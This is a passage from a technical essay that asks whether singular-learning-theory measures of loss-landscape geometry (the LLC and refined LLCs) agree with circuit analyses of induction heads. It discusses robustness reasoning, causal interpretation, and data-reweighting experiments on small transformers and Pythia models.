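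Neither number measures the kind of degeneracy that sets singular learning theory apart from older methods. Ji and colleagues estimated how much the quartic part of the loss would add to the count and found a median of about 0.03% at $s = 10^4$. Within the region where predictions stay the same, the geometry they compared with the circuit was therefore almost entirely ordinary curvature. The count also kept growing with $s$, by a factor of about four for each tenfold increase near $s = 10^6$, so there was no natural dividing line between constrained and free directions.

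### Shared trends and individual parts

If geometry picks out the parts of a circuit, a component's geometry should change when its own importance changes. Ji and colleagues measured importance by how much the model's predictions changed when they zeroed the component. They expected geometry and importance to agree because both depend on how strongly the component affects the predictions. They prove this connection under certain conditions.

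For each component, they correlated the change in geometry between consecutive checkpoints with the change in importance, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For comparison, they repeated the calculation after replacing the component's importance curve with either the median curve of all components or the curve of another component chosen at random. The table gives median rank correlations. The third measure, gain Fisher, is the curvature of the loss as a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down.

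| Compared with | Fisher trace | Direction count | Gain Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own importance | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| The median importance across the model | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| A random other component's importance | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Own importance, 26 circuit components | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Own importance, other 118 components | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

A component's Fisher trace followed the component's own importance (0.51) about as well as it followed the general trend of the model (0.50), so the 0.51 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Some of the agreement was specific to the component, since the correct pairing of trace and importance beat the typical wrong pairing for 82% of components. But the trace would be a poor guide to which components belong to the circuit, because it tracked importance nearly as well outside the circuit as inside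 it.

The reason is that the traces of different components rose and fell together. The median correlation between two components over training was 0.91 for their traces and 0.47 for their ablation effects. A component's trace can also change while its own weights stay the same, because the trace depends on the component's input and on how later layers use its output. Ji and colleagues separated these influences for 33 components by combining weights from neighbouring checkpoints, and found that only about a fifth of the change in trace came from the component's own weights.

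The direction count was more specific to individual components, but its correlation with importance was only 0.09 inside the circuit, where it would have been most useful, compared with 0.47 outside it. The gap remained when the researchers looked at heads and MLPs separately. Ji and colleagues explain that components in the circuit become more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. As in the example with doubled curvatures, this raises the trace without changing the count.

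Gain Fisher correlated very strongly with importance, but it is almost an ablation itself. It measures the effect of scaling a component's output slightly up or down, while zero-ablation scales it to zero. The correlation shows that small and large versions of this intervention usually give consistent results, but not that the geometry of a component's weights reveals its role.

### Rankings, units and spare parts

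Ji and colleagues also ranked all 144 components at the end of training, once by an LLC estimate and once by the effect of ablating them. They estimated the LLC with a slower sampler that accepts or rejects each step and keeps the weights near the checkpoint. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Among the attention heads alone, the correlation on natural text was −0.18.

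Ji and colleagues identified the circuit only on artificial strings, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because they remeasured both the geometry and the ablation effects on natural text. The lower figure is less certain because the natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one.

The correlations also depended on how the researchers scaled the displacements. In the main analysis, they scaled each weight's displacement in proportion to the typical size of the weights around it. When they used the same absolute displacement for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC does not depend on this choice, but the estimates do, so a good or bad match with the circuit may partly reflect the scaling.

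Both accounts have trouble with redundant components. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer back one another up. At step 32,000, zeroing all eight together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 logits, while the effects of zeroing each head separately added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03).

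Ji and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Let a network's output be $a+b-ab$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. The refined LLC of each weight is zero, because changing that weight while the other stays at 1 does not change the output. Measuring the weights one at a time, by ablation or by geometry, would suggest that neither matters.

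Joint measurements can detect such cases, though they did so only weakly in Pythia-1B. Across 43 pairs of components in the circuit, a geometric measure of interaction correlated at about 0.15 with the part of the joint ablation effect that the separate effects do not explain. Across 43 control pairs, the correlation was about 0.05.

These results are compatible with the findings in the two-layer model because the studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues grouped heads by the shape of their curves, and Baker and colleagues grouped them by their responses to different data. Ji and colleagues tested whether one number per component rises and falls with that component's importance. The studies also looked at different skills. Bracket matching in Pythia-1B improves gradually, so it lacks the sudden change that both accounts can identify when induction heads form. Models of this size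 also form induction heads early in training, and applying all three methods to those heads would be a fairer comparison.

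## What would agreement between the two accounts show?

In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, the induction heads appeared within one geometric stage, and their refined LLC curves differed from those of the other heads in their layer. Whether the two accounts confirm each other depends on how likely this match would have been if the geometry and the circuit were unrelated.

### When agreement counts as evidence

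Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods lead to it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains the appeal of robustness with a calculation. If each of $m$ methods has probability $p_0$ of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that they all mislead us is $p_0^m$. Two such methods that each mislead us 20% of the time would both do so only 4% of the time.

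The error rates can't be multiplied this way if the methods share a step. Suppose each method is wrong 20% of the time, and half of those errors come from a step that both use. Both methods are then wrong together about 11% of the time. Adding more methods that use the same step cannot bring the figure below 10%, because the step itself goes wrong that often. Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness.

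*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes two examples from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a structure inside bacteria, which they named the mesosome. Most scientists now think it was an artefact of the way the biologists all prepared their samples. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can turn one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six depended on the same purification, which might have left some active protein behind, but the conclusion was right. A shared step therefore weakens the support that agreement gives a claim, without counting against the claim itself.

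Robustness is more controversial when the methods are theoretical models. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that we can trust a result more if several simplified models produce it despite their different assumptions. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that such agreement guarantees a true result only if we already know that one of the models is true (recounted in Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis*, 2005). Levins answered in *Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that the models share a core of assumptions and differ in the rest. Their agreement suggests that the result follows from the core, but we still have to test the core by observation.

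Wimsatt gives an example of how agreement between models can mislead. Nearly all of twelve models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others, implied that it should rarely matter. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in experiments with flour beetles. He re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each biased the results against group selection. Every model contained at least three of them.

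Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that agreement between experiments and agreement between models need separate treatment, because only experimental results are themselves empirical evidence. Both kinds of agreement occur in the study of induction heads. The LLC and the prefix-matching score are measurements on a real network, so a match between them is an empirical finding. But each account also has a simplified model of why learning is sudden. In the circuit model, the parts of a circuit multiply together, while in the geometric model, a Bayesian posterior switches between solutions. Both models predict a sudden change, but this agreement does little to confirm either because their assumptions are so different.

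### What the two measurements share

Both measurements start from the same network checkpoints. Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption does no harm if it is well established, and nobody doubts which weights a checkpoint contains. The measurements can otherwise go wrong for different reasons. An LLC estimate can be wrong because the sampler is unstable, the tether is too strong, or the checkpoint lies on a slope. The prefix-matching score uses no sampler, but it can mislead because random tokens are unlike real text, or because a head may attend to the right token without copying it.

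If both measurements change at the same time, then, measurement error is an unlikely explanation. It is much harder to conclude that the induction circuit caused the change in the LLC. Stegenga and Menon explain why with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For two pieces of evidence, we may multiply the ratios,

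$$\mathrm{LR}(E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = \mathrm{LR}(E_1)\times \mathrm{LR}(E_2),$$

if the two are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is false, and learning simply sped up throughout the network around step 8,500. The LLC and the head scores might then both change, for a reason unrelated to any link between them. The two measurements are therefore close to independent as checks on whether something happened, but not as evidence that induction heads changed the geometry.

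But requiring full independence may be too strict. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, discusses the experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Robert Brown first saw it in pollen and suspected that it was connected to life, but then he saw it in powdered minerals too. The two experiments shared nearly all their equipment and conditions, so they were far from independent, but the second ruled out the explanation that the motion came from living matter. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions how far Schupbach's approach extends to agreement between models, but here the agreement is between measurements.

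A one-layer model trained on the same text would add useful evidence, because it would share almost everything with the two-layer model except the ability to form the standard induction circuit. If its LLC rose in the same way at the same time, the induction circuit could hardly explain the two-layer model's rise.

### How easily a match could happen by chance

Hoogland and colleagues placed their four stage boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Suppose a change in the circuit counts as a match if it comes within 20% of any boundary. On a logarithmic scale, each of these windows has length $\ln(1.2/0.8) = 0.41$, and the run from step 100 to step 50,000 has length $\ln 500 = 6.21$. Counting the overlap between the windows around steps 6,500 and 8,500 only once, the four windows cover 24% of the run, on either a logarithmic or an ordinary scale. A change at a random moment would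 therefore match some boundary about one time in four.

If we chose four measures in advance, and each changed at an independent random moment, the chance of four matches would be $0.24^4$, or about 0.3%. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after they had found the boundaries, and the more measures researchers try, the easier it is to find four that match.

| Independent measures tried | Chance that at least four match a boundary |
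|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 74% |

Choosing the measures in advance makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose each measure would match a boundary 90% of the time if the stages were real. Four matches out of four measures chosen in advance would then have a likelihood ratio of about 200. Finding at least four matches among twenty measures would have a ratio of at most 1.4, because that many matches would probably occur even if the stages weren't real.

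The number of matches also overstates the evidence when the measures depend on one another. The prefix-matching and in-context-learning scores both change in LM4, but induction heads cause much of the improvement in in-context learning, so these two matches provide little more evidence than one.

A single match is more impressive when the prediction is more specific. A randomly timed change has only a 6.5% chance of falling within 20% of one particular boundary, step 8,500. Researchers can use that figure only if they name the boundary before they see the head scores.

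### Agreement in time, place, direction and content

Two accounts of a training run can agree about when something changed, where in the network it changed, whether the network became more or less degenerate, and what the changed part does. Each kind of agreement would justify a different conclusion.

| Agreement in | Example | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A stage begins as prefix matching starts to rise | The LLC can tell researchers when to look | Which of the changes at that time affected the LLC |
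| Place | Refined LLCs single out the induction heads | Geometry can tell researchers where to look | What those heads compute |
| Direction | The LLC rises or falls as the circuit account predicts | The circuit affects the geometry in the expected way | Whether other changes had the same effect |
| Content | A head's refined LLC is unusually high on the data it specialises in | Geometry carries information about function | The steps by which the head does its job |

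Agreement in time is useful even if it explains nothing, but measures other than the LLC can also provide it. As Hoogland and colleagues mention, Angelica Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that two other measures of complexity, one of them the Fisher information, spiked when language models developed attention patterns that follow syntax. Perhaps many measures of complexity change when a network develops something new, in which case a match in time gives no special support to singular learning theory.

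Agreement about where the change occurs rules out more alternatives, because a change elsewhere in the network cannot easily explain why two particular heads stand out. Those heads still need to be compared with the other components, because a trend shared by all of them, as in Pythia-1B, can also produce a match.

Agreement on whether the LLC rises or falls is often a weak test. The LLC rose in four of the language model's five stages, so anyone who always predicted a rise would have been right 80% of the time. Correctly predicting a fall would be more informative, but only if the circuit analyst made the prediction before seeing the LLC result. An analyst who already knows the result can explain a rise by saying that a new head constrains more weights, or a fall by saying that the head displaces older patterns.

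Predicting the size of the change would be better still. Taken at face value, the rise of 8.62 in LM4 equals the contribution of about 17 quadratic directions. If circuit analysts could work out from the heads' weights how many directions the new circuit constrains, they could compare that count with 17.

Agreement in content would be the most informative, but it is hard to test for without one account influencing the other. Baker and colleagues, for example, used susceptibilities to group the induction heads by their response to induction patterns, but the definition of an induction pattern came from circuit analysis. Wang and colleagues' discovery of the multigram circuit is more convincing, because they had no existing description of it to match.

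### When the accounts disagree

Wimsatt notes that two descriptions of the same thing cannot both be right if they differ about its properties. A mismatch therefore means that the descriptions refer to different things or that at least one is wrong. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, add that researchers can learn more from a failure to agree than from a success. In one of their examples, a new type of model of how scientists share information did not reproduce an earlier result. Its designers identified the assumptions responsible, which clarified where the earlier result applied.

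A circuit can change without measurably changing the LLC of the whole network. Its effect may be too small to detect, a simultaneous change elsewhere may cancel it, or a head may act more strongly along directions that the loss already constrains.

Some changes to a network cannot alter its LLC. Suppose two heads in the same layer swap all their weights. The layer adds its heads' outputs together, so the network still computes exactly the same function. The landscape has the same shape around the new weights as around the old ones, so the LLC is identical. If one head gradually takes over another's role, as happened to induction heads in billion-weight models, the LLC could be the same before and after the handover. The refined LLCs of the two heads would show the difference.

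A circuit change of this kind, with no matching change in the LLC, is compatible with the geometric account, because Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that every change in a circuit appears in the LLC. They do expect large changes to appear, and that expectation would be wrong if induction heads formed in several runs and a reliable sampler found no change in the LLC.

The reverse mismatch, a geometric change with no known circuit behind it, is harder to interpret. It could be an estimation error, as the fall in LM3 may be, or a sign of a structure nobody has found yet, as the rise in LM5 may be.

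The geometry can also change while the network's output stays the same. Suppose a model's output is $uv^2$ and the correct output is 0, so the loss is $u^2v^4$. The output is correct whenever $u$ or $v$ is zero. At $u=0$, $v=1$, the loss rises quadratically as $u$ changes, and the LLC is 1/2. At $u=1$, $v=0$, the loss rises as the fourth power of $v$, and the LLC is 1/4. The weights can move from the first point to the second through the origin without changing the output, even though the LLC halves.

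An unexplained change in the LLC is a reason to look for a new circuit, but not proof that one exists. If a search finds nothing, that is some evidence that the change is an artefact or comes from a change in the weights that does not affect the output. This evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find a circuit had there been one.

### A test with the predictions fixed in advance

Hoogland and colleagues describe their two models as case studies, and they tie the interpretation of each stage to a particular training run. A stronger test would use new runs and make it impossible to adjust either timeline to fit the other. Before training began, the researchers would publish:

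- the sampler settings, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a plateau;
- a rule for dating the induction heads, such as the step at which the highest prefix-matching score reaches a tenth of its final value;
- the LLC boundary that should match that date, and how close it has to be;
- what they would do with a run that has no such boundary.

They would need the last rule because some of Wang and colleagues' runs did not show the fall in the LLC that defines LM3. One team would then calculate the LLC boundaries without seeing the head scores, while another determined when the induction heads formed without seeing the LLC curve. The first team could also repeat its analysis with several samplers and amounts of smoothing, similar to Levins's use of varied models. A boundary that appeared in every analysis would be unlikely to result from any one setting.

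New random starts alone would not make the test very strong. If every run forms induction heads near step 8,500 and has a boundary there, ten matches are little better evidence than one. The researchers should vary when induction heads form, for instance by changing how often the training text repeats itself, since repetition should speed up induction according to Musat and colleagues' theory. They could then check whether the boundaries come in the same order as the induction heads across runs. Six runs have 720 possible orders, so the chance of a perfect match by luck would be about 0.1%.

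More repetition might also change the overall speed of learning, which could put both sets of dates in the same order without any special link between them. Training one-layer models on the same six datasets would help detect this. If their LLC boundaries shifted by similar amounts, the match in the two-layer models would be weak evidence about induction.

The researchers could use the same runs to test whether the two accounts agree on where the change happens. Using only the refined LLCs, the first team would name the two second-layer heads it expects to be induction heads. If three runs each form exactly two induction heads, the chance of guessing both correctly in every run would be about 1 in 22,000.

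The team should also make the same prediction from simpler measurements, such as the trace of the Hessian or the size of each head's weights. If these predicted it just as well, the result would not specifically support degeneracy as the explanation.

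## Does a change in geometry cause the circuit to form?

Even if stage boundaries followed the induction heads through every run, the match could have come about in three ways.

- **The geometry drives the circuit.** The degeneracy of the landscape helps to determine when training reaches a solution with induction heads. Changing the degeneracy would then change when the heads form, or whether they form at all.
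- **The geometry records the circuit.** The heads form because their parts reinforce one another, and the LLC changes because working heads constrain weights that used to be free.
- **The data shape both.** Repetition in the text rewards copying and also changes the loss landscape, so the circuit and the LLC change together without either affecting the other.

The first claim is trivially true in one sense, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and the slope is part of the landscape's shape. The version worth testing is that degeneracy affects training beyond the effect of the slope at the current weights.

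### Why nobody can change the LLC alone

The usual way to test a causal claim is to change one thing and see whether another changes. The philosopher James Woodward made this idea precise in 2003. He defined one variable as a cause of another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while the other relevant variables stay fixed. The intervention must affect the second variable only through the first.

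The LLC does not fit this definition well. For a fixed architecture and dataset, the weights determine the LLC, so we can change it only by changing the weights. Sometimes we can do this without changing the network's output, as in the earlier example with loss $u^2v^4$, where the LLC halves along the way. But training then continues from a different point, where the loss has different slopes, and these differences could explain any later difference in the circuit.

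Philosophers of mind have a similar problem with decisions and brain states. If a decision can't change unless the brain changes too, nobody can intervene on the decision while holding the brain fixed. Baumgartner explains in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that on Woodward's original definition, the decision therefore cannot cause the action that follows. Woodward (2011) replied in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. For example, to find out whether total cholesterol affects the heart, nobody would try to change the total while holding its components, LDL and HDL, constant.

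Baumgartner accepts the cholesterol example because total cholesterol is just the sum of its components. The LLC is similar, since it is defined only in terms of the loss around the weights. We can therefore call the LLC a cause in the same sense as total cholesterol, as a coarse description of what the underlying parts do.

LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which of them rises. Similarly, a network's LLC can rise by 2 in many ways, only some of which involve the induction circuit. The claim that raising the LLC delays induction heads therefore has a clear meaning only if different ways of raising it have roughly the same effect.

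Under Woodward's revised definition, experiments also cannot tell us whether a decision helps to cause an action or only the brain state does. Baumgartner shows that these two models predict the same result for every possible intervention. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, propose a solution in which a brain state may only make a mental state probable, without fixing it. This cannot help with the LLC, because the weights determine its exact value once we fix the architecture and the data, even though estimates of it vary by chance.

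The same argument doesn't apply to the circuit account, even though a head's role in a circuit also depends on the weights, because researchers can override what a head does. When Singh and colleagues clamped activations, the later parts of the network received the clamped values and learned from them. Researchers can't substitute a different value for the LLC in this way, because no step of ordinary training takes it as an input.

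Researchers can, however, change the LLC without moving the weights by changing the data or the architecture. But changing the data also changes the slope of the loss, so it can affect the circuit directly as well as through any change in degeneracy.

### Reweighting the text that induction heads predict

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used geometric measurements to choose training data that would strengthen or weaken the induction circuit. They started from susceptibilities, which measure how a component's expected loss shifts when the data change slightly, and ran the calculation in reverse. Let $dh$ be a list of small changes to the emphasis on each training example, $d\mu$ the resulting changes in the components, and $\chi$ the table of susceptibilities. Then

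$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu.$$

The first equation predicts the effect of a change in the data. The second uses $\chi^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse of the table, to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired $d\mu$.

When the target is one of the table's principal components, the recipe simplifies to changing the emphasis on each token in proportion to its score on that component. Baker and colleagues had found that the second component contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads. Tokens in induction patterns had strongly negative scores, so emphasizing those tokens more should strengthen the circuit.

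Wang and Murfet retrained the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, multiplying the loss on tokens that scored below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They left the loss on tokens with positive scores unchanged and used intermediate factors for scores in between. They trained four models for each setting. Scoring the text took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, so they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it to train for up to about 20,000.

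| Factor | Induction heads | Second component's share of variation (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores, and often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. The values in the last column separate models with a circuit from those without one, but they do not rise with the circuit's strength.

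A simpler explanation, based on the circuit and not on degeneracy, fits this result just as well. In a sample of text that Wang and Murfet show, the most negative tokens are in the second and later appearances of rare biological terms, where an induction head would predict them. Ignoring the loss on these tokens removes most of the benefit of copying, so few induction heads should form. Wang and Murfet report no LLC curves for these runs, so there is no evidence that the reweighting changed the degeneracy before it changed the heads.

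The experiment does show that susceptibilities can identify the data a circuit learns from. But ignoring the induction tokens also changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets, word parts, and word endings, so the intervention was not perfectly selective.

### Removing the reward for copying with a simple rule

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed induction heads without measuring geometry. Their training method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the context. For example, once "the Dursleys" has appeared, HAPAX ignores the loss on "Dursleys" when it follows a later "the".

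They trained a model with a billion weights this way. The rule removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the model repeated random sequences with 66% lower accuracy than an ordinary model. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. That head's score rose over about 1,800 steps rather than suddenly.

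The reduced training signal cannot explain this. Şahin and colleagues trained another model while ignoring the same number of tokens in each context, chosen at random. At step 5,000 it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Wang and Murfet had no such control. A rule like HAPAX, applied with the same factors of 0, 2 and 4, would be a more informative control for their experiment. If using susceptibilities changed the circuit more than the simple rule did, with fewer side effects, that would show that susceptibilities contain useful information beyond which tokens repeat.

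The HAPAX results also suggest that attention scores can misidentify induction heads. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Wang and Murfet measured the circuit with attention scores, so some of the extra induction heads they counted may not have copied tokens.

Some prefix matching may develop without any reward for copying. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads from a trained model and inserted it into an untrained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining fragments of words, so they can develop even if copying is not rewarded and give later heads something to match.

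Suppressing induction did not stop the model from learning other tasks from examples in its context. In one such task, the model sees several countries paired with their capitals and has to name the capital of another country. When none of the examples shared the target's answer, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% over 34 tasks that require more than copying, and the ordinary model averaged 15.1%. Yet the HAPAX model showed no sudden improvement in its in-context-learning score. The jump in that score during LM4 may therefore be weak evidence of in-context learning beyond copying.

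### Which data speed up the heads

HAPAX removes nearly all the reward for copying, but smaller interventions also affect how fast induction heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* identified the most influential training examples with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss but do not measure degeneracy. It then retrained Pythia models (14 to 160 million weights) over the period when the heads normally form.

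Training without the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads or made them weaker. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had almost no effect. In every case, the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the influential examples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. This fits the results of HAPAX and *Patterning*. Ordinary text contains so much repetition that other examples can replace the missing ones, and only removing nearly all of that repetition prevents the heads from forming.

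The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database rows, and meaningless text that repeats "Aczg" over and over. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores by 10% to 16% in models of four sizes.

Patterns chosen with the smallest model raised the largest model's score by 9.8%, while patterns chosen with the largest model raised it by only 2.6%. If the patterns had worked because they suited the loss landscape around a particular model's weights, those chosen with the largest model should have helped it at least as much. This is only one comparison, but it favours the simpler explanation that induction heads need fairly general repetition.

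Repetition may affect how strong the heads become more than when they start to form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied how many training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, while keeping the batch size and context length fixed. More repetition made the prefix-matching scores rise faster and higher. The scores also tended to start rising earlier, but this was not statistically significant. Scores that rise faster reach any given level sooner, which may partly explain what Wang and Murfet saw when they increased the emphasis on induction patterns.

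The start of the rise depended mostly on the batch size $B$, in passages, and the context length $C$, in tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of training steps before the rise as

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

The equivalent formula for the number of tokens predicted values that correlated at 0.986 with those observed in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference. Researchers can therefore predict the start of the change in these models without measuring the heads or the geometry.

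The formula does not hold for every model, though. With the batch size of 100 and context length of 1,024 that Hoogland and colleagues used, it gives about 1,400 steps, but the prefix-matching scores in their model began to rise at about step 8,500. That model is much smaller than any in the fit and has a smaller vocabulary, and the formula also omits settings such as the learning rate. Even where the formula works, degeneracy could still play a role, because batch size and context length could affect the geometry too.

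### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment in *Patterning* tests the driving claim more directly, because Wang and Murfet chose data to change the LLC itself. They used a task from Li and colleagues (2025), in which a small transformer reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are correctly nested. Two rules fit all the training data. Nested checks the nesting properly, while Equal-Count checks only that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data leave out sequences on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", so researchers can use them to test which rule a network has learned. A network's score is the share of these sequences it rejects, which is near 1 for Nested and near 0 for Equal-Count.

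Both rules can reach the same training loss, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC, lower-order terms aside. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training examples in 30 existing networks and compared the three networks closest to each rule. Two types of incorrect sequence stood out:

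- **Almost nested:** a correctly nested sequence followed by two extra closing parentheses. More of these should raise the LLC of Nested.
- **Almost equal:** a sequence whose counts differ by two and in which, for at least half the time, more parentheses have closed than opened. More of these should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

They generated thousands of new examples of each type and replaced some of the original incorrect sequences with them. They then estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset, without changing the weights. They also trained 100 new networks per dataset, one for each combination of ten random starts and ten data orderings.

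| Training data | LLC of Equal-Count networks | LLC of Nested networks | Average score of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested examples | Hardly changed | Rose substantially | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal examples | Fell | Fell much more | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested examples, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. More almost-equal examples shifted the networks towards Nested, also as predicted. These examples were meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but both LLCs fell. The LLC of Nested fell further, so the difference between the two still changed as intended, and according to the theory, this difference is what should matter.

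Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes tiny ones. By their figures, almost-nested examples went from about 0.5% of the incorrect sequences to about 37%, and almost-equal examples from about 4% to roughly 70%. They also chose the examples partly by judgement, rather than directly from the equation. The examples that most favoured raising the LLC of Equal-Count were correctly nested sequences, but Wang and Murfet used incorrect ones that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe.

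Taken literally, the Bayesian formula also predicts a much sharper choice than the networks made. At equal loss, its leading terms give odds between the rules of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between their LLCs. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1, and even a difference of 0.06 gives odds of about 2 to 1. The original data produced a mixture of rules, which the posterior would match only if the LLCs were almost exactly equal or the lower-order terms cancelled the difference. More likely, the random start and the order of the data often determine which rule a network learns. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis, and count their results as further evidence for it.

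A simpler explanation doesn't involve the LLC. Each sequence can be drawn as a path that goes up for an opening parenthesis and down for a closing one. Both types of added example end two steps away from the starting level, so they are about equally hard to reject by counting. But a network can also learn to reject paths that drop below the starting level, which is part of checking the nesting. An almost-nested path drops below only in its last two steps, so it provides very little signal for learning this check. An almost-equal path is below the starting level for at least half its length, which makes the violation easy to detect. If networks tend to learn whichever check is easier on their data, almost-nested examples should favour Equal-Count and almost-equal examples should favour Nested.

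This explanation predicts both shifts, including the one in which the LLCs moved the opposite way from what was intended, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could test it with datasets for which it and the LLCs predict different results. For instance, they could add sequences that drop far below the starting level but lower the LLC of Equal-Count more than that of Nested. If no such dataset exists, the LLC may simply be a good summary of how easy each rule is to learn.

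### Adding weights that change only the geometry

A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and add redundant weights to the architecture that alter the LLC without letting the network compute anything new. For example, we could multiply each attention head's output by an extra trainable number $s$. The network can already scale that output by changing the head's output matrix, so the set of functions it can compute stays the same.

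To see what this does to the LLC, suppose a head has two output weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the best solution is to switch the head off. If we replace $w$ by $s\,(v_1, v_2)$, the loss becomes $s^2(v_1^2+v_2^2)$, and we can switch the head off by setting either $s = 0$ or $v_1 = v_2 = 0$.

| Weights with the head off | LLC | Directions in which $w$ can start to move |
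|---|---|---|
| Original network, $w=(0,0)$ | 1 | Both |
| $s=1$, $v=(0,0)$ | 1 | Both |
| $s=0$, $v=(1,0)$ | 1/2 | One |
| $s=0$, $v=(0,0)$ | 1/2 | None |

If degeneracy drives training, a network in one of the last two rows should keep the head off for longer than the original network does, even after the data begin to reward switching it on. But the last column gives another reason to expect the same delay. With gradient $g$ in the original weights, gradient flow moves $w$ according to

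$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\left(s^2 g + v\,(v\cdot g)\right),$$

while in the original network it is simply $-g$. Where $s$ and $v$ are both small, the head learns slowly whatever the LLC is.

The problem affects all smooth redundancy of this kind. If small changes to the new weights can still move the original weights in every direction, the new weights only add free directions, which don't affect the LLC. A redundancy can change the LLC only if, to first order, it stops the original weights from moving in at least one direction, and gradient descent then stalls in that direction. Any redundancy that changes the LLC at a point therefore also changes how the network learns there.

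Experiments suggest that such effects can be large. Attention heads commonly store their matching matrix in a redundant form, as separate query and key matrices. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) mentions work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that this separation could make simplified attention layers train very differently. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), versions with a single matrix and with separate matrices trained similarly when data were scarce, although the separate matrices ended with lower error on new data. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) traces one such effect to how fast a head learns where to attend relative to how fast it learns what to copy.

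Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) removed redundancy instead. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, they fixed some weights at random values so that rearranging a network's units would no longer leave its function unchanged. Independently trained networks then had much lower loss barriers between them, and Bayesian training was faster. But removing a symmetry need not change the LLC, just as swapping two heads leaves it unchanged. Where symmetries create degenerate points, removing those symmetries also changes the slopes. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) describes how symmetries produce saddle points that trap networks in simpler solutions.

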